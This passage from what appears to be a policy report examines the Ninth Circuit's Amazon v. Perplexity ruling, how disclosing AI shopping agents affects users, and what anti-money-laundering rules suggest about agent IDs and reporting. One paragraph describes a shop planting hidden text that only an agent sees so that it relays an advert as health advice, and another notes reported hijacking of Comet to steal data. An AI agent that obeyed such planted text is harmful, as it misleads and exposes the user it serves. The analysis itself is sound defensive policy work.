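The court reasoned that the act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. Because the Assistant is "a tool, not a person", the judges asked whether Perplexity had used it to enter Amazon's computers. They concluded that Perplexity probably hadn't, because the user had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, and Perplexity's receiving screenshots and sending instructions didn't amount to entry.

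Amazon had relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept triggering messages on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. The court said the earlier judges had simply assumed that Power Ventures accessed Facebook. It also applied the rule that courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges worried that, under Amazon's reading, ordinary customers might commit a crime by helping Perplexity enter the site.

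| Question | What the Ninth Circuit said |
|---|---|
| **Who accessed Amazon's computers?** | The user, on the evidence so far |
| **Could Perplexity be the one accessing them if it had more control over the agent?** | Left open |
| **Is the user's permission enough, or does Perplexity need Amazon's too?** | Not decided |
| **Did Perplexity break the act's separate provision on fraud?** | Not decided, because Amazon didn't raise it on appeal |
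| **Could Perplexity be liable for the agent's actions under other laws, such as tort?** | Left open |
| **Can Amazon restrict agents through its terms of service?** | The ruling doesn't prevent Amazon from regulating its users' access this way |

The ruling therefore neither gives agents a right to hide nor requires them to identify themselves. The dispute centered on the missing signal, but the court would have reached the same answer about access if Comet had announced the Assistant on every page. According to Kaba, Amazon's terms already require agents to be transparent. Amazon can still try to enforce those terms and to detect agents. PYMNTS's *A Court Just Decided Your AI Browser Isn't a Hacker* (2026) reports that the law firm Ropes & Gray advises websites to tighten their terms, put sensitive data behind a login, and use bot detection and rate limits.

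Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September. The ruling concerned only a temporary order, so Amazon can still pursue its claims in the district court.

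The ruling may protect fewer agents over time. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, points out that the ruling depended on the Assistant working through the user's own browser, while agents increasingly run on their providers' servers. A court might decide that a provider does access the shop when the agent runs on its servers. The agent the teacher runs at home fits the ruling's reasoning well, but an approved deployer's agent might not.

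Users may also become the next targets. In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what the decision means for Perplexity's users if they are the ones accessing Amazon. He worries that websites will put up more contractual barriers, forcing people to check whether they have permission before each visit. But he also asks why the law shouldn't support a website owner who has clearly refused agents. Owners need the power to refuse access to protect against hostile attacks, but he expects them to claim more of it than they need.

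### What each side stands to gain

Amazon cited security and service as its reasons. Kaba pointed to reports that attackers could hijack Comet to steal data. He also complained that the Assistant might not choose the best price and didn't offer to add items to an existing delivery. He argued that transparency would let websites and agent makers discuss these problems.

The Ninth Circuit found the evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks in the declaration by Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. The complaints about service are more revealing than those about security, because a shop that may exclude any agent for shopping badly can decide how its customers compare products. Customers can already stop using an agent that picks poor deals.

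Amazon also has commercial reasons to prefer that people shop without an agent or with its own tools. It launched its own AI agents in 2025, and The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* notes that shopping agents could threaten its income from sponsored products. An agent may ignore an ad that would have tempted its user. *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity, in its appeal, accused Amazon of trying to stifle competition and "bombard" users with ads. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that the company is talking to the makers of shopping agents, so it may accept some agents on negotiated terms.

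Perplexity wants to offer shopping on Amazon without needing Amazon's approval. It would also gain valuable information. Kaba wrote that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories but disclaim responsibility for keeping them secure.

Other groups that the outcome could affect also took sides. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, argued that bots which misidentify themselves to enter protected websites harm the sites' owners. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, argued that liability here would discourage journalism and research. For instance, a researcher testing whether a shop charges agents more needs some visits that the shop can't recognise as an agent's.

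In this case, a large retailer with its own agents wanted to use identification to exclude a rival's agents. No court has decided whether this was anticompetitive, and one dispute can't show how identifiers affect competition overall.

### What users lose even if shops admit their agents

The teacher might prefer not to say that software placed her order. She doesn't have to tell the supermarket when her nephew types it for her, and the supermarket gets the same money either way. The case for disclosure is stronger when an agent deals with a person. Someone who answers the phone may spend ten minutes being patient with a caller, or confide in it, and would reasonably want to know it is a machine. Chan and colleagues note that the EU AI Act contains a duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system.

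This choice is separate from privacy. Separate identifiers would make the teacher harder to track, but a shop could still refuse all agents, because it needs to know only that software is acting.

Disclosure can do more harm to a disabled user. The supermarket could refuse the teacher's agent without realising that she can't easily shop without one. An exemption for disabled people would let her use the agent, but she would have to tell every shop about her eyesight. A better rule might stop shops from refusing agents for ordinary purchases unless they offer another way to order that she can use.

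Recognition could also change what people pay. The supermarket might charge agents £5.70 for coffee that costs other customers £6, because agents compare prices at every shop in town. It might instead charge them £6.60, because no person is looking at the price. If an agent's identifier stayed the same from week to week, the supermarket could learn that the agent accepts £7 but not £7.50, and set the price accordingly. It can already learn this from the teacher's customer account, so an identifier would matter most at shops where she has no account.

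Chan and colleagues warn that services might also use what IDs reveal about users to rank them, and unfairly refuse some if the information merely correlates with fraud. They compare this to abusive-language detection software that is biased against African American English. They add that using the information could be unjust even if it did help predict fraud.

A recognised agent is also easier to manipulate. Chan and colleagues expect advertisers to try to get agents to recommend their products, and political actors to try to use agents to influence users' votes. The supermarket could send the teacher's agent a page that human customers never see, with an added line saying that its own coffee suits people with high blood pressure. If the agent passed this on as advice, the teacher would have no reason to suspect an advertisement. Websites can plant such text without identifiers, but an identifier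 that lasts for months would let their operators learn which text works on a particular agent. A record of each page as the agent received it would help expose the practice.

### Gentler requirements

Chan and colleagues suggest that services could cap requests from agents without IDs instead of refusing them. A limit of 20 pages a minute would delay the teacher by a few minutes a week and would stop a faulty agent from sending thousands of requests. A cap is much more restrictive where speed matters. If concert tickets sell out in five minutes, capping an agent could have the same effect as banning it.

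Limits on agents without IDs are also hard to set, because a website may have only their network addresses to count by. A ticket reseller can rent hundreds of addresses, while a whole university may share a few, so a limit strict enough to stop the reseller could also block students shopping for themselves. For ordinary purchases, though, a generous limit is better than refusing agents without IDs altogether.

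Free, automatically issued certificates could help people who run their own agents. Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automated issuing the certificates websites need for secure (HTTPS) connections. Software for running agents could request an ID in the same way, so the teacher wouldn't need a deployer or any technical skill to get one.

The comparison is weaker for accountability. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a particular web address, but the teacher's agent has no such address. A free certificate could let the supermarket recognise a returning agent and block it after bad behaviour, but a spammer could request a new certificate every time. An anonymous credential could limit each person to, say, five certificates, but somebody would first have to check who each person was. Let's Encrypt also succeeded partly because browsers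 trust its certificates as they trust paid ones. Shops would likewise have to accept the agents' free certificates, and a supermarket with a list of approved deployers might see no reason to do so.

Voluntary standards would avoid a legal mandate, but they can still become hard to refuse. Chan and colleagues note that HTTPS became normal without central enforcement because browsers, search engines and other organisations promoted it. Browsers now warn people about websites that lack it. That pressure fell on website owners and mostly protected visitors, whereas pressure to adopt agent IDs would fall on the visitors. If the largest shops required IDs, the teacher would have little practical choice about using one. A voluntary standard would protect her better if it also placed obligations on shops, such as accepting any valid ID and giving a reason when they block one.

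Governments could require IDs only for high-stakes services, such as large payments and phone calls to people. The teacher's £60 grocery order would not need one, and if her bank demanded an ID for an £8,000 transfer, she could ring the bank and make the transfer herself. This requirement is the easiest to justify because it excludes agents from few everyday activities. But it limits only what the state requires, so the supermarket could still demand an ID for a box of tea unless another rule stopped it.

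Lawmakers could also reward compliance with lighter liability. A deployer that issued IDs, kept records and answered complaints promptly might have to pay for a mistake only if it had been careless, while other deployers would pay regardless. This would encourage identification without banning anyone, but it would shift part of the cost of mistakes to victims. The restaurant owner who received 300 kilograms of unwanted fish might learn which company's agent had ordered it but get no compensation if the company had not been careless.

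Lawmakers could avoid that by leaving compensation unchanged and changing who has to prove what. If a deployer couldn't produce a record of a disputed order, the court could presume that the deployer's agent was at fault. This would give deployers a reason to keep records without leaving the restaurant owner worse off. People who run their own agents would need a simpler version, such as keeping a copy of each order for 60 days, or the rule would again favour large deployers.

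## What do anti-money-laundering rules teach about the costs and benefits?

For more than fifty years, anti-money-laundering (AML) rules have required banks to identify their customers, keep records and report certain transactions. The rules aim to stop criminals from making their earnings look legitimate. These duties closely resemble what researchers propose for AI agents, and there are decades of evidence on their costs and benefits.

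The American rules began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) describes how Congress kept adding to them, making laundering a crime in 1986 as part of the "war on drugs" and expanding checks on customers after the attacks of September 2001. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets similar international standards and reviews how well each country applies them.

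### The five parts of the system

Suppose a used-car dealer opens a business account. The bank checks his identity and finds out who owns his company, a step called know-your-customer (KYC). It then keeps records of his transactions.

If a car dealer deposits $12,000 in cash in one day, the bank must send a currency transaction report to FinCEN, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, even if nothing seems wrong. If he deposits $9,500 in cash every day for a week and has hardly any cars to sell, the bank should send a suspicious activity report, and it is not allowed to tell him. When he wires money to a supplier abroad, the transfer must include details of the payer and the payee. In the United States, this "travel rule" applies to transfers of $3,000 or more.

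Each part has a rough counterpart for agents.

| Part | Counterpart for agents | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Customer identification** | A deployer checks its users and links each agent to one of them | A user can start 1,000 agents in a minute, or copy one to a machine the deployer doesn't control |
| **Record keeping** | Activity records | A record of a transfer has a few fields, while an agent's record may contain its user's private plans |
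| **Threshold reports** | Reports of large payments by agents | Many harmful acts, such as deleting files, have no amount |
| **Suspicious activity reports** | A deployer reports an agent that seems to be running a scam | Few people know what suspicious behaviour by an agent looks like |
| **Travel rule** | An agent's ID and delegation chain accompany each request | Banks need a licence, but anyone can run an agent |

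Judging what is suspicious is the hardest part of anti-money-laundering rules to apply to AI agents. A bank knows roughly what a car dealer earns, and the $10,000 reporting threshold gives him an obvious reason to deposit $9,500. An agent that collects the names of 300 employees from a company's website might be preparing a fraud or a sales campaign, and its deployer has much less experience to judge by than a bank does.

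### How much do investigators use the reports?

Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In 1996 they filed just over 60,000 suspicious activity reports.

Investigators never open most of the cash reports. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement had accessed about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. That figure counts only access through FinCEN's portal. Several agencies also download the data into their own systems, which now account for about 96% of searches, so the true share may be higher. But even with those systems included, agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's reports during 2023.

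Suspicious activity reports should be more useful, because someone has judged each one worth sending. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a bank lobby group, found that the median bank that tracked responses from investigators heard back on 4% of its reports in 2017. This figure probably understates the reports' value, since an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank.

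FinCEN's figures are more favourable. Of the cases that the tax authority's criminal investigators opened in 2025, 88.6% had a main suspect who appeared in at least one report filed under the act. But only 11.7% of their investigations started from such a report. Cash reports accounted for 9.2% of that 11.7%, or about 1% of all investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, misreads this figure as 9.2% of all investigations.

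The reports therefore seem to help mainly with people investigators already suspect. Even the 88.6% figure doesn't show that the reports changed the outcome, because anyone who runs a busy cash business will appear in many of them.

Investigators could get much of this benefit without a central database. Section 314(a), another part of the American rules, lets them send banks the names of people they reasonably suspect of laundering or terrorism, and the banks search their own records. In 2025 they made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people or companies and got 64,259 positive responses. Deployers could answer similar requests about agents and keep everyone else's records to themselves.

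### What the system costs and what it catches

Estimates of the cost of complying with anti-money-laundering rules are large and rough. Two Republican chairmen on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) put it at $59 billion a year. Their figure comes from a survey of the United States and Canada for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools. A similar survey cited by Judge and Kashyap put the worldwide cost at $274 billion in 2022. Both figures cover compliance with financial crime rules in general, and banks would do some of that work anyway to protect themselves from fraud.

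Staff time is a large part of the cost. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute spent an average of 21.41 hours on each suspicious activity report, ten times FinCEN's estimate. FinCEN did not count the time spent reviewing alerts and deciding which to investigate. If all 4.8 million reports took 21 hours each, they would occupy about 50,000 people full time for a year.

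The best-known attack on the system is Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020). As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), it estimates that the authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. It puts businesses' spending on compliance at more than $300 billion, about 100 times the amount intercepted.

Judge and Kashyap cite other low estimates of the share recovered, 0.2% from the United Nations and 1.1% from Europol, the EU's police agency. All these estimates, including Pol's, depend on a guess about how much money criminals make. If the true total were $1 trillion, Pol's 0.1% would become 0.3%, still a tiny share. The more serious objection is that recovering money is only one of the system's aims.

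### Does the system deter crime?

If the rules scare criminals away from banks, banks will hold less criminal money to seize. Judge and Kashyap point out that a very effective system might therefore seize little, and that large seizures might come from a poor system that misses far more. They conclude that the American rules deter crime, but think the system falls well short of what it could achieve.

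Much of their evidence concerns investigations rather than deterrence. In a GAO survey of more than 5,000 staff at six agencies, 72% said they had used the reports in existing investigations. The same infrastructure helped the United States and its allies block or freeze more than $58 billion belonging to sanctioned Russians by March 2023. Pol's comparison leaves out these benefits.

The figures on tax come closer to showing deterrence. From 2009, more than 100,000 American taxpayers disclosed secret offshore accounts in return for lower penalties, and paid over $11 billion. Some presumably came forward because they feared being caught. But the system had missed these accounts until then.

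In *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (2025), Nazzari and Reuter reviewed the evidence and found no sign that laundering was declining or becoming harder or more expensive. If the rules deterred launderers, one would expect the price of their services to rise. Nazzari and Reuter did find that the control system helps the police act against criminal enterprises.

At a conference in the Bahamas in January 2025, FATF's vice-president, Jeremy Weil, disputed their verdict. According to Sharman (2025), in *The Sixth Bahamas Conference on Financial Crime*, Weil called the system a work in progress and said that FATF's next reviews would put more weight on results. Another objection at the session was that nobody knows what the world would look like without the rules. That is true, but it is equally a reason to doubt confident claims that the rules work.

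Comparisons between countries could provide some of the missing evidence. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, compared reports filed in EU countries between 2006 and 2014 with convictions in the following years. Countries with more reports had more convictions, though less than proportionally. The relationship disappeared once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries and a general trend over time. The data are old, and convictions don't measure deterrence either, but the results give no reason to expect that more reports alone would help.

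Governments could avoid some of this uncertainty when regulating AI agents. They could introduce reporting in one industry first, such as payments, and decide beforehand what to measure, such as victims' losses or the time it takes to stop a faulty agent. After two years they could compare that industry with others. AML rules spread to almost every country before anyone had made such a comparison.

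### Why banks report too much

A bank may face an enormous fine for failing to report a launderer, but sending a useless report wastes only staff time. Baer (2017), testifying for a bank lobby group, told Congress that compliance officers therefore file as many reports as possible to protect themselves. Jensen and colleagues describe an economic model by Takáts, who compares this behaviour to crying wolf. In the model, as fines rise, banks send more reports about less suspicious customers, and investigators find it harder to pick out the important reports.

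A law that fined deployers for every scam they failed to report would probably have the same effect. A deployer could report thousands of odd but harmless sessions in an afternoon, because software can write the reports.

Yet heavy fines haven't made banks reliable at stopping money laundering. TD Bank agreed in 2024 to pay about $3 billion over its anti-money-laundering failures. Authorities have fined virtually every large American and western European bank, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). Banks can profit from launderers, and deployers would have a similar conflict of interest, since a scammer who runs 500 agents may pay them more than 100 honest users combined.

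### Most alerts would be false

Even an honest deployer with a good monitor would raise many false alarms, because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 agent sessions are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 950 harmful sessions and 9,990 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
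| **Not flagged** | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts are correct, or about 9%. If the deployer suspended every flagged user, it would punish more than ten innocent people for each guilty one. If staff spent 15 minutes on each alert, the reviews would take about 2,700 hours, including 2,500 spent on harmless sessions.

Even if the monitor caught all 1,000 harmful sessions, still only 9% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct alerts to 49%.

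A second check could help even more. If a different monitor with the same error rates examined the 10,940 flagged sessions, about 900 harmful and 100 harmless ones would remain, so 90% of the final alerts would be right. But this assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, and two AI models might well both flag a novelist's research as a crime.

Banks already filter their alerts in stages. The banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. If investigators followed up 4% of the reports, only about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. A bank may therefore do a lot of work for each case that interests the police, though the other alerts weren't necessarily all false.

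### Split payments and dropped customers

Congress made it illegal to split transactions to avoid a report, and in 1987 the Treasury required banks to add up related cash transactions made on the same day. Banks should also report such splitting as suspicious.

Splitting often leaves a visible pattern. If banks must report transactions of 7,500 and many customers pay in 7,499, some are probably avoiding the rule. Sharman describes a study that looked for such clusters in anonymised data from Spar Nord, a Danish bank, and found no evidence of splitting. One bank's data can't show how common splitting is elsewhere, but overseers could use the same test on agents' payments without learning who the users are.

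Inflation has also made the American threshold cover smaller transactions in real terms. The Treasury set it at $10,000 in 1972, equivalent to about $72,880 in 2023. GAO estimates that adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Any money threshold for agents should therefore rise automatically with prices.

The harm to customers is harder to count. Maryland Today's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes Alida, a retiree whose card stopped working while she was buying groceries. Someone had deposited a suspicious $10,000 cheque in her name, and her bank treated her as a criminal and closed her account. She couldn't get her social security payments, and no other bank in Maryland would take her. Clearing her name took 16 months and the help of a lawyer, who concluded that she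 was a victim of identity theft.

Regulators told banks to judge each customer's risk separately but also fined them for keeping risky ones. Sharman explains that many banks responded by cutting off entire types of business, such as firms that send migrants' money home. Nazzari and Reuter found that this has made it harder for people in poor countries to use financial services.

Deployers could easily behave the same way. If they faced large fines for agents that contact strangers, they might refuse every small charity that wanted an agent to phone donors. A user who loses access should at least get a reason and a chance to appeal to a person, especially if most alerts are false.

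### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have recently been trying to get fewer and more useful reports, and have dropped some duties altogether.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| **March 2025, made permanent in August 2026** | FinCEN ends the duty of US companies to report their real owners to it |
| **April and July 2026** | FinCEN and other regulators, and later the Federal Reserve, propose that banks concentrate on higher-risk customers |
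| **September 2026** | Regulators confirm that banks may tell a customer that a frozen account relates to suspected fraud, without revealing any report |
| **September 2026** | FinCEN renews an order for reports of cash transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 near parts of the Mexican border |
| **November 2026** | FinCEN withdraws a plan to extend the travel rule to much smaller cross-border payments and to cryptocurrency |
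| **November 2026** | FinCEN proposes that banks need not check a company's owners again whenever it opens another account |

Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes anti-money-laundering changes from July to September. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports the plan's withdrawal, and Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) covers FinCEN's latest proposal.

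The Federal Reserve's proposal would direct enforcement at "significant or systemic" failures, which should weaken the motive to report everything. The border order is a useful model for overseeing agents because it covers particular postcodes and expires on 1 March 2027 unless FinCEN renews it. The latest renewal covered a smaller area.

The $10,000 threshold has not changed so far. A Senate bill would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years (ABA Banking Journal, 2025, *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*). A House committee has also advanced a bill to raise reporting thresholds. FinCEN's director said in July that the Treasury might act itself (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). The long delay suggests that a reporting rule is much easier to introduce than to scale back, even when auditors and members of both parties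 agree that it collects too much.

Removing a reporting duty can also leave a gap. The change to ownership reporting exempted more than 99% of the companies that previously had to report. GAO warned that American shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, can pose significant risks of illicit finance, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). If an AI agent's ID names a deployer that turns out to be a shell company, someone harmed by the agent may never find the people behind that company.

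### Customer checks for computing power

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose applying know-your-customer (KYC) rules to companies that rent out the computers on which AI models train and run. The US government would require these companies to check their customers, keep records and report high-risk customers. The checks would apply above a threshold of computing power, which the government would adjust over time to cover developers of the most advanced models and leave others alone.

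This scheme would avoid two problems with AML reports. Computing power is easy to measure, and the government would receive far fewer reports because few customers buy enough to train an advanced model. But a developer could stay below the reporting threshold by splitting its work between several providers, as launderers split deposits. The scheme would also reveal little about agents in use, because someone who rents a single machine to run a scam agent would be far below any threshold meant for training advanced models.

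In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training. He didn't revoke the 2021 order behind the identity checks at that time.

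### "Know your agent"

Businesses have adapted the name of the banks' "know your customer" rules, calling checks on AI agents "know your agent". In April 2025, Mastercard announced a system for registering shopping agents and giving them restricted payment credentials. In October that year, Visa introduced a protocol that lets approved agents sign their requests, so shops can distinguish them from other bots.

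Loosemore wants services to check credentials and limit important actions, and also to confirm that the person's permission covers the exact request and send the person a receipt they can use to challenge a mistake. For the fish order, the wholesaler would have checked the start-up's signature and the office manager's spending limit, then sent her a receipt showing the restaurant's address. She might have noticed the error before the van left.

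KYC rules require a bank to learn who its customer is, while Loosemore wants services to check a person's permission without learning more about the person than they need. His scheme also requires no routine reports to the state, which are the most expensive and least used part of the AML system. The drawback is that nobody would connect a scammer's dealings with one shop to those with another until a victim complained.

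Loosemore thinks the early payment schemes show that signed instructions, restricted payments and proper records can work together, but he doesn't know whether the same will be true in health care, housing or benefits. These measures also wouldn't help with every problem that AI causes for public services. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. Each objection came from a real person who was entitled to object, so checking identity and permission wouldn't have stopped any of them.
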